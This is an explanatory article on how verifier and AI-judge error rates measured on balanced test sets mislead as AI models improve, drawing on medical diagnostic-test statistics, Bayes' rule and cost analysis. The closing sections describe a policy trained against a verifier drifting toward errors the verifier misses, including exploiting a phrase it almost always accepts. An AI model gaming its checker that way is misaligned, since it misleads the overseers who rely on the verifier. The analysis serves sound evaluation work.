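# Why verifier accuracy measured on balanced test sets misleads as AI models improve

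## Verifiers, balanced test sets and the error rates they report

A verifier is a program, person or second AI model that accepts or rejects an AI model's answers. The model being checked is the policy, which many papers call the generator. Developers rely on verifiers because AI models write far more than people have time to read. Developers usually judge a verifier by its score on a test set with about as many wrong answers as correct ones, then use it on a policy that may be wrong much less often and make different kinds of mistakes. Doctors have long had the same problem with diagnostic tests, which researchers evaluate on one group of patients and clinics use on another.

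*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, groups automatic verifiers by what they compare an answer with. An answer checker extracts the final answer and tests whether it matches an answer key, so it has to recognise that 1/2 and 0.5 are equal. An execution-based checker runs a program against unit tests or passes a formal proof to proof-checking software. A model-based verifier is a language model that reads the answer and gives a verdict, with or without the answer key.

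One use of verifiers is in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The policy writes several answers to the same question, the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and the training algorithm makes the rewarded answers more likely. The common algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the verifier accepts two answers out of eight, each accepted answer gets a weight of about +1.7, whether or not it is correct, and each rejected answer gets about −0.6.

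Developers also use verifiers to choose among candidate answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had models write 64 answers to each problem, discarded the ones a verifier rejected, and measured the share of the remaining answers that were correct. Finally, verifiers screen output before anyone uses it. For example, *HALLMARK* (2026) compares citation checkers, which look for invented or garbled references in a bibliography.

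### The four outcomes

An answer is right or wrong, and the verifier accepts or rejects it. The table shows the four possible outcomes, with invented counts for 1,000 answers.

| | Verifier rejects | Verifier accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is wrong | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Answer is correct | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

The policy error rate is the share of all answers that are wrong, which is 50% in this table. The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier rejects, here 400 of 500, or 80%. The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 100 of 500, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects, here 50 of 500, or 10%. These last three rates are proportions of a row, while the residual error rate is a proportion of a column. It is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, here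 100 of 550, or 18%.

The residual error rate matters most to whoever receives the accepted answers, and it can vary widely even when the detection rate barely changes. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) checked programs by Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with public unit tests, the sample cases that come with a programming problem. The tests caught 89% of the wrong programs on one set of problems, LiveCodeBench, and 88% on another, TACO. Yet 24% of the accepted programs were wrong on LiveCodeBench and 64.5% on TACO, because the model wrote wrong programs more often on TACO. Public tests reject no correct program, so the share of wrong programs can be calculated from the published rates as about 75% on LiveCodeBench and about 94% on TACO. Out of 1,000 TACO programs, about 113 wrong ones and only 62 correct ones would pass the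 tests.

Calculating any of these rates requires a reference standard, which is the best available judgement of which answers are wrong. Researchers choose what counts as wrong. Zhou and colleagues count an answer as correct when its final result matches the known one, whatever the reasoning. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, asked mathematicians to grade solutions to olympiad problems step by step, and count a solution as wrong if any step is faulty. A verifier that accepts a correct result with a flawed derivation therefore makes a false acceptance under the second standard but no error under the first.

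### Medical and machine-learning names

Medicine uses the same two-by-two table. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) explains it using a blood test for prostate cancer, with biopsy as the reference standard. Of 2,162 men, 499 had clinically significant cancer, and the test flagged 489 of them, a sensitivity of 98%. It cleared only 263 of the 1,663 men without such cancer, a specificity of 16%. Of the 273 men it cleared, 10 (just under 4%) had clinically significant cancer.

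Most verifier papers call the correct answer "positive", whereas clinicians use the word for the diseased case, because the test is looking for disease. The "true negative rate" in these papers is therefore what a clinician would call "sensitivity".

| Term | Medicine (disease is positive) | Most verifier papers (correct answer is positive) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy error rate | Prevalence | 1 − share of correct answers |
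| Detection rate | Sensitivity | True negative rate |
| False-acceptance rate | 1 − sensitivity | False positive rate |
| False-alarm rate | 1 − specificity | False negative rate |
| Residual error rate | 1 − negative predictive value | 1 − precision |

The convention has exceptions. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta about AI models that judge other models' output, treats a violation of the rules as the positive case, as a clinician would treat a disease. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) uses the unambiguous terms "false acceptance rate" and "false rejection rate", but its "prevalence" is the share of answers that are correct.

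### Why test sets are balanced

Labeling answers is slow, and measuring how well a verifier detects rare errors takes many labels. Suppose a policy gets 5% of questions wrong and a team can label 1,000 answers. A random sample would contain about 50 wrong answers. If the verifier rejects 80% of those, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate extends about 11 percentage points either way. With 500 wrong answers the margin would be 3.5 points, but the team would have to label about 10,000 randomly sampled answers to find that many. In Pandit and colleagues' project, a solution took an average of 90 minutes to grade and another 63 to review. At that pace, 10,000 labels would take about 25,500 hours.

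Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is also misleading when one class is rare. A verifier that accepts everything is right 95% of the time on the random sample but only 50% of the time on a balanced set. The same problem affects verifiers that catch some errors. Collot and colleagues describe two judges and a test set of 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% were violations. One judge caught 76% of the violations with a false-alarm rate of 15%, and the other caught 57% with a false-alarm rate of 8%. The second judge has the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, although it misses many more violations.

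Their remedy is balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of correct answers accepted. By that measure the first judge scores higher, 81% to 75%. Balanced accuracy gives both rows of the table equal weight regardless of how many answers each holds, so it equals plain accuracy when the rows are the same size. Some benchmarks rescale it. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests programs that check AI agents' work, doubles it and subtracts 100, so that a verifier that always gives the same verdict scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100.

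Researchers can balance the test set itself as well as the score. Zhou and colleagues drew eight of each model's 64 answers to a problem, four correct and four wrong where possible. If a model had fewer than four of either kind, they kept all of those and filled the remaining places with the other kind. When a model gets 60 of its 64 answers right, the test set includes all four wrong answers but only four of the 60 correct ones, so the error rate is 50% in the test set, compared with 6% in the model's full set of answers.

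Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a different method to reach the same balance in *VerifyBench*. They collected 176,000 answers from 22 models, had people label a selection, and discarded labelled answers until each of 1,000 questions had exactly one correct and one incorrect answer, which they said was to limit bias from class imbalance. They did not balance a harder companion set, made of answers on which leading models disagreed, and it has 291 correct and 709 incorrect answers. In an unrelated 2025 benchmark, also called *VerifyBench*, 45% of answers are correct and 55% are incorrect.

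The proportion of wrong answers in each of these sets reflects how the builders chose answers, so it cannot be used to estimate how often any particular policy errs.

### What one balanced figure hides

The verifier in the invented table detects 80% of wrong answers and accepts 90% of correct ones, so its balanced accuracy is 85%. Verifiers with very different error rates could have the same balanced accuracy.

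| On 500 wrong and 500 correct answers | Strict verifier | Lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 95% | 75% |
| False-alarm rate | 25% | 5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 25 | 125 |
| Correct answers rejected | 125 | 25 |
| Residual error rate | 6% | 21% |

The lenient verifier accepts five times as many wrong answers as the strict one. Someone who screens medical advice would want the strict one. Someone who can easily check the answers again later might prefer the lenient one, because it rejects fewer correct answers. According to Zhang and Martinez's formula, the false-acceptance and false-alarm rates on a balanced set add up to 2 × (1 − accuracy), so accuracy determines their sum but not how it divides between them. For five open models, they predicted this sum from the accuracy that Yan and colleagues had published, and each prediction came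 within about six percentage points of the sum they then measured.

Real verifiers can have the same balanced accuracy but different error rates. On Pandit and colleagues' olympiad solutions, two OpenAI models, o4-mini and gpt-oss-120B, both reach a balanced accuracy of 83.9%, but o4-mini wrongly accepts 30% of the flawed solutions and gpt-oss-120B accepts 20%. The difference is larger between two weaker verifiers that both score about 57%. Llama-3.3-70B accepts nearly every correct solution but detects only 16.5% of the flawed ones. Skywork-PRM-7B, a small model built to score reasoning steps, detects 96% of the flawed solutions but accepts only 18% of the correct ones.

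Pandit and colleagues also report the harmonic mean of the same two rates, which penalises verifiers that do much better on one than the other. It drops to 28% for Llama and 30% for Skywork, which shows that both have a serious problem, but readers need the two separate rates to see that they fail in opposite directions. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which tests recent models as checkers of advanced proofs, reports both rates and finds that the models' main weakness is rejecting invalid proofs. Many other benchmarks report less detail. According to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025), those that score final answers, such as RewardBench, use plain accuracy.

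A low balanced accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a test is bad. The prostate test that Monaghan and colleagues describe also has a balanced accuracy of 57%. The researchers behind it set the cut-off so that 95% of the men it cleared would be free of significant cancer, and they accepted many false alarms in exchange.

The case for balanced accuracy is strongest when choosing a judge to compare how often AI models misbehave, which is the use Collot and colleagues have in mind. Youden's J is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, and balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2. The difference a judge measures between two models' rates of misbehaviour is J times the true difference. A judge with a J of 0.61 shows a true gap of 10 points as 6.1, and a judge with a higher J shrinks it less. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, selecting by balanced accuracy found the best of three judges 75% of the time,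 against 67.5% for plain accuracy.

But the derivation requires the judge to have the same detection and false-alarm rates on both models' output. The simulation assumes this too, because it gives each judge one pair of rates for all five models it assesses. If a judge misses more of the stronger model's errors, part of the gap it measures between the two models comes from the judge. Collot and colleagues partly anticipate this problem when they ask for test sets with responses from several models, to capture biases specific to each model.

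### Rarer errors and different errors

A balanced test set fixes what share of the answers is wrong and which wrong answers the verifier has to catch. As the policy improves, both stop matching the answers it produces, for separate reasons.

As models improve, errors become rarer, so answers move from the top row of the two-by-two table to the bottom row. If the kinds of error stay the same, this is a prevalence shift, and the proportions within each row do not change. Monaghan and colleagues illustrate this with their prostate test, which should catch the same share of cancers whether 10 or 1,000 of the 2,162 men have the disease. The residual error rate changes because it is calculated from both rows.

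The remaining errors also differ in kind. Weak models often contradict themselves or make basic arithmetic mistakes, and Zhou and colleagues found fewer such surface errors in the wrong answers of stronger models. This is a change in the case mix, or spectrum, which is the make-up of the wrong and the correct answers, above all how easy each is to recognise. It alters the proportions within the top row, so a detection rate measured on the old errors need not hold for the new ones. A change in the detection or false-alarm rate caused by a change in case mix is called a spectrum effect. Sampling four right and four wrong answers per problem does not prevent it, because this fixes the number of wrong answers but not their difficulty, which depends on the models that wrote them.

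Researchers can correct for a prevalence shift with arithmetic once they have estimated the policy's new error rate. To detect a spectrum effect, they have to label an on-policy sample, which is an unselected set of answers from the policy that the verifier will check. Almost all the verifier error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected came from fixed sets of outputs.

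## What changes when errors become rarer but no harder to spot

In a pure prevalence shift, the policy makes the same kinds of mistakes as before, but less often. This changes some of the verifier's metrics a lot and leaves others unchanged. Bayes' rule gives the size of each change.

### Applying Bayes' rule

Write e for the policy error rate, a for the false-acceptance rate and f for the false-alarm rate. The chance that a randomly chosen answer is wrong and the verifier accepts it is e × a. The chance that it is correct and the verifier accepts it is (1 − e) × (1 − f). Dividing the wrong accepted answers by all accepted answers gives the residual error rate:

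residual error rate = e·a / (e·a + (1 − e)·(1 − f))

The verifier rejects a share e × (1 − a) of all answers rightly and a share (1 − e) × f wrongly, so:

false alarms as a share of rejections = (1 − e)·f / ((1 − e)·f + e·(1 − a))

The table applies both formulas to the hypothetical verifier from the previous section, which detects 80% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. The counts are for 10,000 answers.

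| Policy error rate | Wrong, accepted | Correct, accepted | Residual error rate | Wrong, rejected | Correct, rejected | False alarms as a share of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 4,500 | 18.2% | 4,000 | 500 | 11% |
| 20% | 400 | 7,200 | 5.3% | 1,600 | 800 | 33% |
| 5% | 100 | 8,550 | 1.2% | 400 | 950 | 70% |
| 1% | 20 | 8,910 | 0.2% | 80 | 990 | 93% |

In every row the verifier accepts one wrong answer in five. If errors only become rarer, this false-acceptance rate stays the same, and a smaller share of the accepted answers is wrong.

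The best-known lesson about testing for rare conditions is that most positive results are false. Here the rare condition is an error, so the lesson applies to the verifier's rejections. Most verifier papers call an accepted answer "positive", so a reader could mistakenly conclude that rare errors make acceptances untrustworthy.

Altman and Bland (1994), in *Statistics Notes*, explain the same arithmetic to doctors with a study of liver scans in which 75% of the patients had abnormal livers. Of the 81 patients with a normal scan, 27 (33%) had an abnormal liver. In a clinic where only 25% of patients had abnormal livers, about 5% of those with a normal scan would have an abnormal liver, but the share of abnormal scans that were right would fall from 88% to 45%.

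The calculation is simpler with odds. For the verifier in the table, a rejection multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by 8, which is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. An acceptance divides the odds by 4.5. As the policy's error rate falls, the starting odds fall but these factors stay the same. When 1% of answers are wrong, the odds start at 1 to 99 and a rejection raises them to 8 to 99, so a rejected answer has a 7.5% chance of being wrong. Doctors call the factor of 8 a likelihood ratio, and Altman and Bland warn that a high one does not make a positive result a good sign of disease.

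### What a rejection is worth

At a policy error rate of 50%, the verifier raises one false alarm for every eight errors it catches. At 1%, it raises more than 12 false alarms for every error it catches. A person reviewing the rejected answers would spend nearly all their time on correct ones. In reinforcement learning, most of the answers that training makes less likely would be correct.

When failures become rarer, a smaller share of a detector's alerts are right, even if the detector is no worse at telling failures from good runs. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) built a detector for silent failures, in which an AI agent leaves a customer-service task unfinished but reports no error. In their main test set, 596 of 660 runs were failures. With that many failures, 97% to 99% of the detector's alerts were right. If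 5% of runs failed, only 25% of its alerts would be right, and if 1% failed, only 6% would be. These figures all fit a detector that catches about 63% of failures and flags 10% of good runs. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using it to decide which runs people should review first. Citation checkers have the same problem. Based on *HALLMARK*'s figures, if 2% of references were invented, about 24 of every 25 references that GPT-5.1 flags would be genuine.

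Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, moves the other way. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained copies of a small open model with two AI verifiers and tracked each verifier's precision on the answers of the model it trained. They caution against using those figures to compare the verifiers, because a change in the quality of the model's answers can by itself raise or lower a verifier's precision.

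### Plain accuracy

Eisenberg, a physician, points out that a test's plain accuracy always lies between its sensitivity and specificity, and exactly midway when half the patients have the disease. The accuracy of the verifier in the table rises from 85% when half the answers are wrong to 89.9% when 1% are wrong. Someone who saw only these two numbers might think the verifier had improved.

The accuracy of a program that accepts everything rises far more, from 50% to 99%. A real verifier is more accurate than this program only if it rejects more wrong answers than correct ones. For the verifier in the table, that requires a policy error rate above 11%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) concludes that comparing accuracies from samples with different prevalences generally makes no sense.

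### Choosing between verifiers with the same balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy avoids this problem because it ignores how common errors are. For the same reason, a team cannot rely on it to choose a verifier. The strict and lenient verifiers compared earlier both score 85%, but the strict one accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 25% of correct ones, while the lenient one accepts 25% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones.

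To choose between them, the team has to put a price on each kind of mistake. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give the expected cost per answer:

expected cost = e·a × (cost of a missed error) + (1 − e)·f × (cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a missed error costs $10 and a false alarm, which makes someone recheck the answer, costs $1. The table shows the cost of the verifier's mistakes for 10,000 answers.

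| Policy error rate | Strict verifier | Lenient verifier | No verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $3,750 | $12,750 | $50,000 |
| 20% | $3,000 | $5,400 | $20,000 |
| 5% | $2,625 | $1,725 | $5,000 |
| 1% | $2,525 | $745 | $1,000 |

The strict verifier is much cheaper when half the answers are wrong, but the lenient one becomes cheaper once the policy's error rate falls below about 9%. At a 1% error rate, the strict verifier is worse than no verifier. It prevents 95 errors, saving $950, but it also raises 2,475 false alarms, which cost more than that.

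When two verifiers have the same balanced accuracy, the stricter one is better only if a missed error is worse than (1 − e)/e false alarms, where e is the policy's error rate. That threshold is 1 false alarm at an error rate of 50%, 4 at 20%, 19 at 5% and 99 at 1%. Treating the two verifiers as equally good at an error rate of 1% therefore implies that one missed error is as bad as 99 false alarms, which might be reasonable for drug doses but probably isn't for restaurant recommendations.

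*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares two AI models that had similar balanced accuracy but accepted unsupported claims at different rates. Each model judged whether a document supported a claim, using 495 claims that people had already labelled. Jev, a cheap commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability but no text, had a balanced accuracy of 73.3%, averaged over 11 datasets. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 73.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. Yet Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims, while Astra accepted 14.1%.

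Do Rosario and Atef argue that a component meant to catch unsupported claims should be judged by how many it lets through. Astra let through fewer than Jev, but their published counts imply that it also rejected more of the supported claims, 26.6% against Jev's 18.2%. If half of all claims were unsupported, Astra's mistakes would do less harm than Jev's as long as a missed error was at least about as harmful as a false alarm. If 1% were unsupported, a missed error would have to be about 92 times as harmful as a false alarm. This comparison leaves out the price of running the models, which was $8.93 per thousand claims for Astra and about 5 cents for Jev.

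A verifier with clearly higher balanced accuracy can also be the worse choice. Collot and colleagues describe two judges with balanced accuracies of 81% and 75%. The first caught 16 more of the 83 violations but raised 64 more false alarms, so it is the better filter if a missed violation does more harm than four false alarms. If only 1% of responses were violations, a missed violation would have to do more harm than about 36 false alarms. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for comparing AI models, where these harms do not arise, so this is a reason not to extend their advice to filters.

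Health services face the same choice. In *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, Bentley, Catanzaro and Ganiats (2012) compared two blood tests for latent tuberculosis. One has 81% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and the other has 88% and 86%. In the United States, where they put the infection rate at 4.7%, switching to the more sensitive test would find 329 more infections per 100,000 people but produce 12,389 more false positives, or about 38 for each extra infection found. In Ivory Coast, where the infection rate is 54.6%, it would produce about 1.5 more false positives for each extra infection found. They recommend that health services set test thresholds locally, although manufacturers usually set a single threshold worldwide.

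### What stays the same

When errors become rarer and nothing else changes, the verifier's detection, false-acceptance and false-alarm rates stay the same, and so does anything calculated from them alone. Figures that also depend on how many answers are right or wrong will change.

| Same verifier | Policy error rate 50% | Policy error rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 80% |
| False-acceptance rate | 20% | 20% |
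| False-alarm rate | 10% | 10% |
| Detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate | 8 | 8 |
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Plain accuracy | 85% | 89.9% |
| Share of all answers rejected | 45% | 10.7% |
| F1 score for finding wrong answers | 0.84 | 0.14 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of rejections that are correct. It falls sharply when errors are rare because so few rejections are correct.

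These changes are predictable from balanced test results. In *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, Williams (2020) trained a simple classifier, tested it on 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative cases, and used the results to calculate its precision with a tenth as many positives. The calculation closely matched a test on 500 positives and 5,000 negatives.

Many verifiers give each answer a score, and the developer chooses the cut-off for rejection. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. A pure prevalence shift doesn't change the curve, but it changes which cut-off is best. Provost and Fawcett show that the cheapest cut-off is where the slope of the curve equals (1 − e)/e times the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a missed error. With the prices above, that slope is 0.1 when half the answers are wrong and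 9.9 when 1% are. The curve is steepest where the verifier rejects the fewest answers, so the developer should make the verifier more lenient as errors become rarer. Collot and colleagues recommend the cut-off with the highest balanced accuracy, where the slope is 1 regardless of the error rate.

A team can rule out some verifiers without knowing the error rate or how much harm each kind of mistake does. If it plots several verifiers on one ROC graph and stretches a string around the upper-left side of the points, a verifier below the string is never the best choice. Provost and Fawcett call this boundary the ROC convex hull.

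Probability scores need adjusting when errors become rarer. Suppose a verifier's probabilities are accurate on a balanced set, and it gives an answer a 90% chance of being wrong. If the policy errs only 1% of the time, the real chance is about 8%. Flores and colleagues give a formula for this adjustment. When the future prevalence is unknown, they propose averaging a model's performance over a plausible range.

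### The assumption behind the arithmetic

All of this assumes that the proportion of wrong answers changes but nothing changes within the wrong answers or within the correct ones. Machine-learning researchers call this label shift. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, prove that a fixed classifier then keeps the same error rate within each group. The classifier's verdict depends only on its input, so if the wrong answers look the same as before, it will reject the same share of them. The paper's example is a pneumonia outbreak, in which more people fall ill but the disease looks the same on an X-ray.

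If a team builds a balanced set by collecting a policy's answers and discarding correct ones at random until half of those left are wrong, the assumption holds exactly. The set differs from the policy's full output only in its proportions of correct and wrong answers, so the detection rate measured on it applies to that policy.

Assuming fixed error rates is less safe when the policy changes. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned against it when a class contains subgroups that grow or shrink at different speeds, or when the features of a case determine its class. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, thought the warning was overstated. They pointed to cases where the class produces the features, as an infection produces a fever. If more people catch the infection,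 its symptoms become more common but occur in the same proportions. In their factory example, an aging heating element spoils more fluorescent tubes, but the defect looks the same.

But Fawcett and Flach agreed that error rates can change when subgroups change unevenly. They gave the example of telephone fraud, where different groups of fraudsters behave differently. AI answers are more like the fraud example than the fever example. Wrong answers include both arithmetic slips and subtle gaps in a proof, and training may not reduce them at the same rate. An answer's content also determines whether it is wrong, which is the other situation Webb and Ting warned about. Even in medicine, the conditions that would keep sensitivity and specificity fixed are rarely met, according to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016).

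## Why the false-acceptance rate rises when errors become subtler

If a verifier catches most arithmetic slips but misses most gaps in proofs, and training the model removes the slips faster than the gaps, the verifier will accept a growing share of the remaining errors, even though it hasn't changed.

### An average over kinds of error

The false-acceptance rate is a weighted average. Write w₁, w₂ and so on for the share of wrong answers that contain each kind of error, and a₁, a₂ and so on for the chance that the verifier accepts each kind. Then:

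false-acceptance rate = w₁·a₁ + w₂·a₂ + …

Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of obvious errors, 30% of moderate errors and 80% of subtle errors. A weak policy gets half its answers wrong, and 70% of its errors are obvious, 20% moderate and 10% subtle. A strong policy gets 5% of its answers wrong, and 5% of its errors are obvious, 25% moderate and 70% subtle. The table gives the counts for 10,000 answers from each.

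| Kind of error | Chance of acceptance | Weak policy: wrong | Weak policy: wrong and accepted | Strong policy: wrong | Strong policy: wrong and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 5% | 3,500 | 175 | 25 | 1 |
| Moderate | 30% | 1,000 | 300 | 125 | 38 |
| Subtle | 80% | 500 | 400 | 350 | 280 |
| All | | 5,000 | 875 (17.5%) | 500 | 319 (64%) |

The strong policy makes 90% fewer errors, but obvious errors fall by more than 99% and subtle ones by only 30%. Most of the remaining errors are therefore subtle, and the false-acceptance rate rises from 17.5% to 64%. As a result, the number of errors that the verifier accepts falls by less than two thirds.

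If the verifier also rejects 5% of correct answers, 3.4% of the answers it accepts from the strong policy are wrong. A team that measured the 17.5% false-acceptance rate on the weak policy and adjusted only for the new policy's error rate would have forecast 1.0%. The people who receive the answers are still much better off than with the weak policy, where 15.6% of accepted answers were wrong. But most of the improvement comes from the policy, since only 5% of the strong policy's answers would be wrong without a verifier. To bring that down to 3.4%, the verifier rejects 181 wrong answers and 475 correct ones out of every 10,000.

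The verifier's balanced accuracy falls from 89% to 66% because its detection rate depends on the mix of errors. Collot and colleagues warn that a judge's error rates can differ between models because AI judges tend to favour their own output and that of related models. Subtler errors would also make those rates differ, even if the judge did not have this bias.

A general rule covers all these cases. Let s be the fraction of each kind of error that survives as the policy improves. In the example, s is 0.7% for obvious errors, 12.5% for moderate ones and 70% for subtle ones. Then:

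new false-acceptance rate = old rate + Cov(s, a) / (average of s)

The covariance and the average are both taken over the weak policy's errors. The covariance is positive if the errors that survive most often are also the ones the verifier accepts most often. In a pure prevalence shift, every kind of error survives equally often, so the covariance is zero and the rate stays the same. The rule doesn't depend on how rare the errors are, so a policy that replaced obvious errors with subtle ones would raise the rate even if it was wrong just as often.

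The same averaging happens in medicine. In *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*, Barton, Ethier and colleagues (2017) give a simplified example in which 80% of people with rheumatoid arthritis carry an antibody called rheumatoid factor. A perfect test for the antibody would therefore have a sensitivity of 80% for the disease. In juvenile arthritis the antibody is more common when the disease starts later, so the same test would detect a smaller share of cases among younger patients. Barton and colleagues conclude that sensitivity has a definite value only for a specified test, disease and group of people.

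### Why a verifier misses borderline cases

Real errors range continuously from obvious to subtle, rather than falling into three groups. Signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology, treats the evidence of an error as a matter of degree. Suppose the verifier scores how suspicious each answer looks and rejects answers above a cut-off. The scores of correct answers vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so a cut-off of 1.645 rejects 5% of them. Errors raise the expected score. If obvious errors raise it by 3.3, moderate errors by 2.2 and subtle errors by 0.8, the verifier accepts 5%, 30% and 80% of them respectively, as in the example above.

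Lowering the cut-off enough to catch 95% of the subtle errors would make this verifier reject 80% of the correct answers. If errors only became rarer, the developer could look for a better point on the same ROC curve, but subtler errors move the whole curve towards the diagonal, where the verifier does no better than chance.

Zhou and colleagues examined individual solutions to see why verifiers miss the errors of strong models. In their examples, a strong model makes an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasons consistently from it to a well-organised wrong answer. Such an answer lacks the self-contradictions that often reveal a weak model's errors.

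In signal detection theory, errors can be rare without being subtle. In a model that Brenner and Gefeller published in 1997, a single change makes cases of a disease both rarer and subtler. The model treats the disease as the upper end of a continuous trait, as when doctors diagnose diabetes if fasting glucose is at least 7.0 mmol/L. The test measures the trait with some error. Someone far above the line will test positive despite a small measurement error, but someone just above it has almost an even chance of testing negative. If the whole population becomes healthier, fewer people are above the line, and those who are tend to be closer to it. Sensitivity therefore falls as the disease becomes rarer. Brenner and Gefeller found that sensitivity can depend on prevalence about as strongly as the predictive values do.

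The model applies to AI answers if we assume that each answer has some level of flaws and counts as wrong when that level exceeds a threshold. Suppose the levels follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the verifier estimates each level with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.5. The verifier then accepts half of the wrong answers right at the threshold, 16% of those half a unit above it and 2% of those a full unit above. As the policy improves, the whole curve shifts toward lower levels.

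| Policy error rate | False-acceptance rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.8% | 14.8% | 85.2% |
| 20% | 20.7% | 8.4% | 85.4% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 3.5% | 85.5% |
| 1% | 28.7% | 1.2% | 85.1% |

The false-acceptance rate nearly doubles because the average wrong answer moves from 0.80 units above the line to 0.34. But correct answers move further below the line, so false alarms become less common, and the two changes almost cancel out in the balanced accuracy. Someone who retested the verifier on each policy but looked only at balanced accuracy would see almost no change.

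Usher-Smith and colleagues ran simulations of the same type. When they moved the average of the trait and kept the line fixed, sensitivity and specificity both varied by 30%. They then simulated a second population with two clusters, in which most people were clearly ill or clearly healthy. When 20% of people had the disease, the test missed 15% of cases in the first population and 2% in the second. So even in this model, the false-acceptance rate depends on how many cases lie near the line as well as on how common errors are.

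Clinical data can show the same pattern. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) reports that a smear test caught 93% of cervical abnormalities in women referred to a clinic but 70% in women attending routine screening. The test's specificity was 60% in the referred women and 94% in the screened women.

The Brenner and Gefeller model suits answers that can be wrong by degrees, such as summaries, where a team has to decide how much inaccuracy counts as an error. It suits arithmetic less well, because the answer to an arithmetic problem is either right or wrong, and one with a dropped minus sign is as wrong as nonsense. Signal detection theory still explains why a verifier misses subtle errors in such problems, but only experiments can establish whether a better policy's errors are subtler.

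### When the verifier selects the errors

A verifier can also change the mix of errors itself. Suppose a policy trains on the answers that the verifier accepted, and afterwards makes each kind of error in proportion to how many of them got through. The survival fraction s is then the same as the acceptance chance a, and the general rule becomes:

new false-acceptance rate = E[a²] / E[a] = E[a] + Var(a) / E[a]

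Here E means the average over the old errors, so E[a] is the old false-acceptance rate. A variance is never negative, so selection can't lower the rate. The rate stays the same only if the verifier accepts every kind of error equally often.

The verifier in the example accepted 175 obvious, 300 moderate and 400 subtle errors from the weak policy. If the policy's errors after one round of training have the same proportions, 20% are obvious, 34% moderate and 46% subtle, and the false-acceptance rate rises from 17.5% to 48%. A second round raises it to 68%, and further rounds bring it closer to 80%, the rate for subtle errors.

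After one round of this process, the policy's error rate falls from 50% to 15.6%, because the verifier accepted 95% of the correct answers and only 17.5% of the wrong ones. The share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted also falls, from 8.8% to 7.4%. A team tracking either figure would see an improvement, even though the verifier now accepts almost half of the policy's wrong answers.

This calculation assumes that the policy makes new errors of the same kinds and that the verifier is as likely as before to catch each one. If the policy instead repeats, word for word, wrong answers that the verifier has already accepted, a deterministic verifier will accept all of them again. A team therefore learns nothing by rerunning such a verifier on answers that have already passed it.

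Selection also requires the verifier's mistakes to depend on the answer's content. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors, which are unrelated to the response's content, from systematic errors, which depend on features such as its format or a keyword. A verifier that accepted a random 17.5% of wrong answers would accept every kind of error at the same rate. The variance in that rate across kinds of error would be zero, and training would leave the false-acceptance rate at 17.5%.

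The formula describes an idealised case. Gupta and Joshi report that no one has yet developed a theory of GRPO-style training for errors that a policy can learn to exploit. A short training run might select only weakly for such errors, but a policy that discovers a phrase the verifier almost always accepts could use it far more often than the formula predicts.

Errors can become subtler even without selection by the verifier. A larger model trained on better data may correct more of its careless mistakes before it finishes an answer, and mistakes that are easy for the policy to detect are often easy for a verifier too. Zhou and colleagues had 15 existing models each check answers from all 15. They trained none of the models against the verifiers in the study, yet the verifiers still caught fewer of the stronger models' errors.

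A second verifier that played no part in training can help distinguish the two causes. Let a and b be the first and second verifiers' chances of accepting each kind of error. Selection by the first verifier changes the second one's false-acceptance rate from E[b] to E[b] + Cov(a, b)/E[a]. When the two verifiers miss unrelated kinds of error, the covariance is zero and the second verifier's rate doesn't change. If the errors have become harder for any verifier to spot, both rates rise. The comparison may be hard to interpret, because AI verifiers tend to miss the same errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading AI judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

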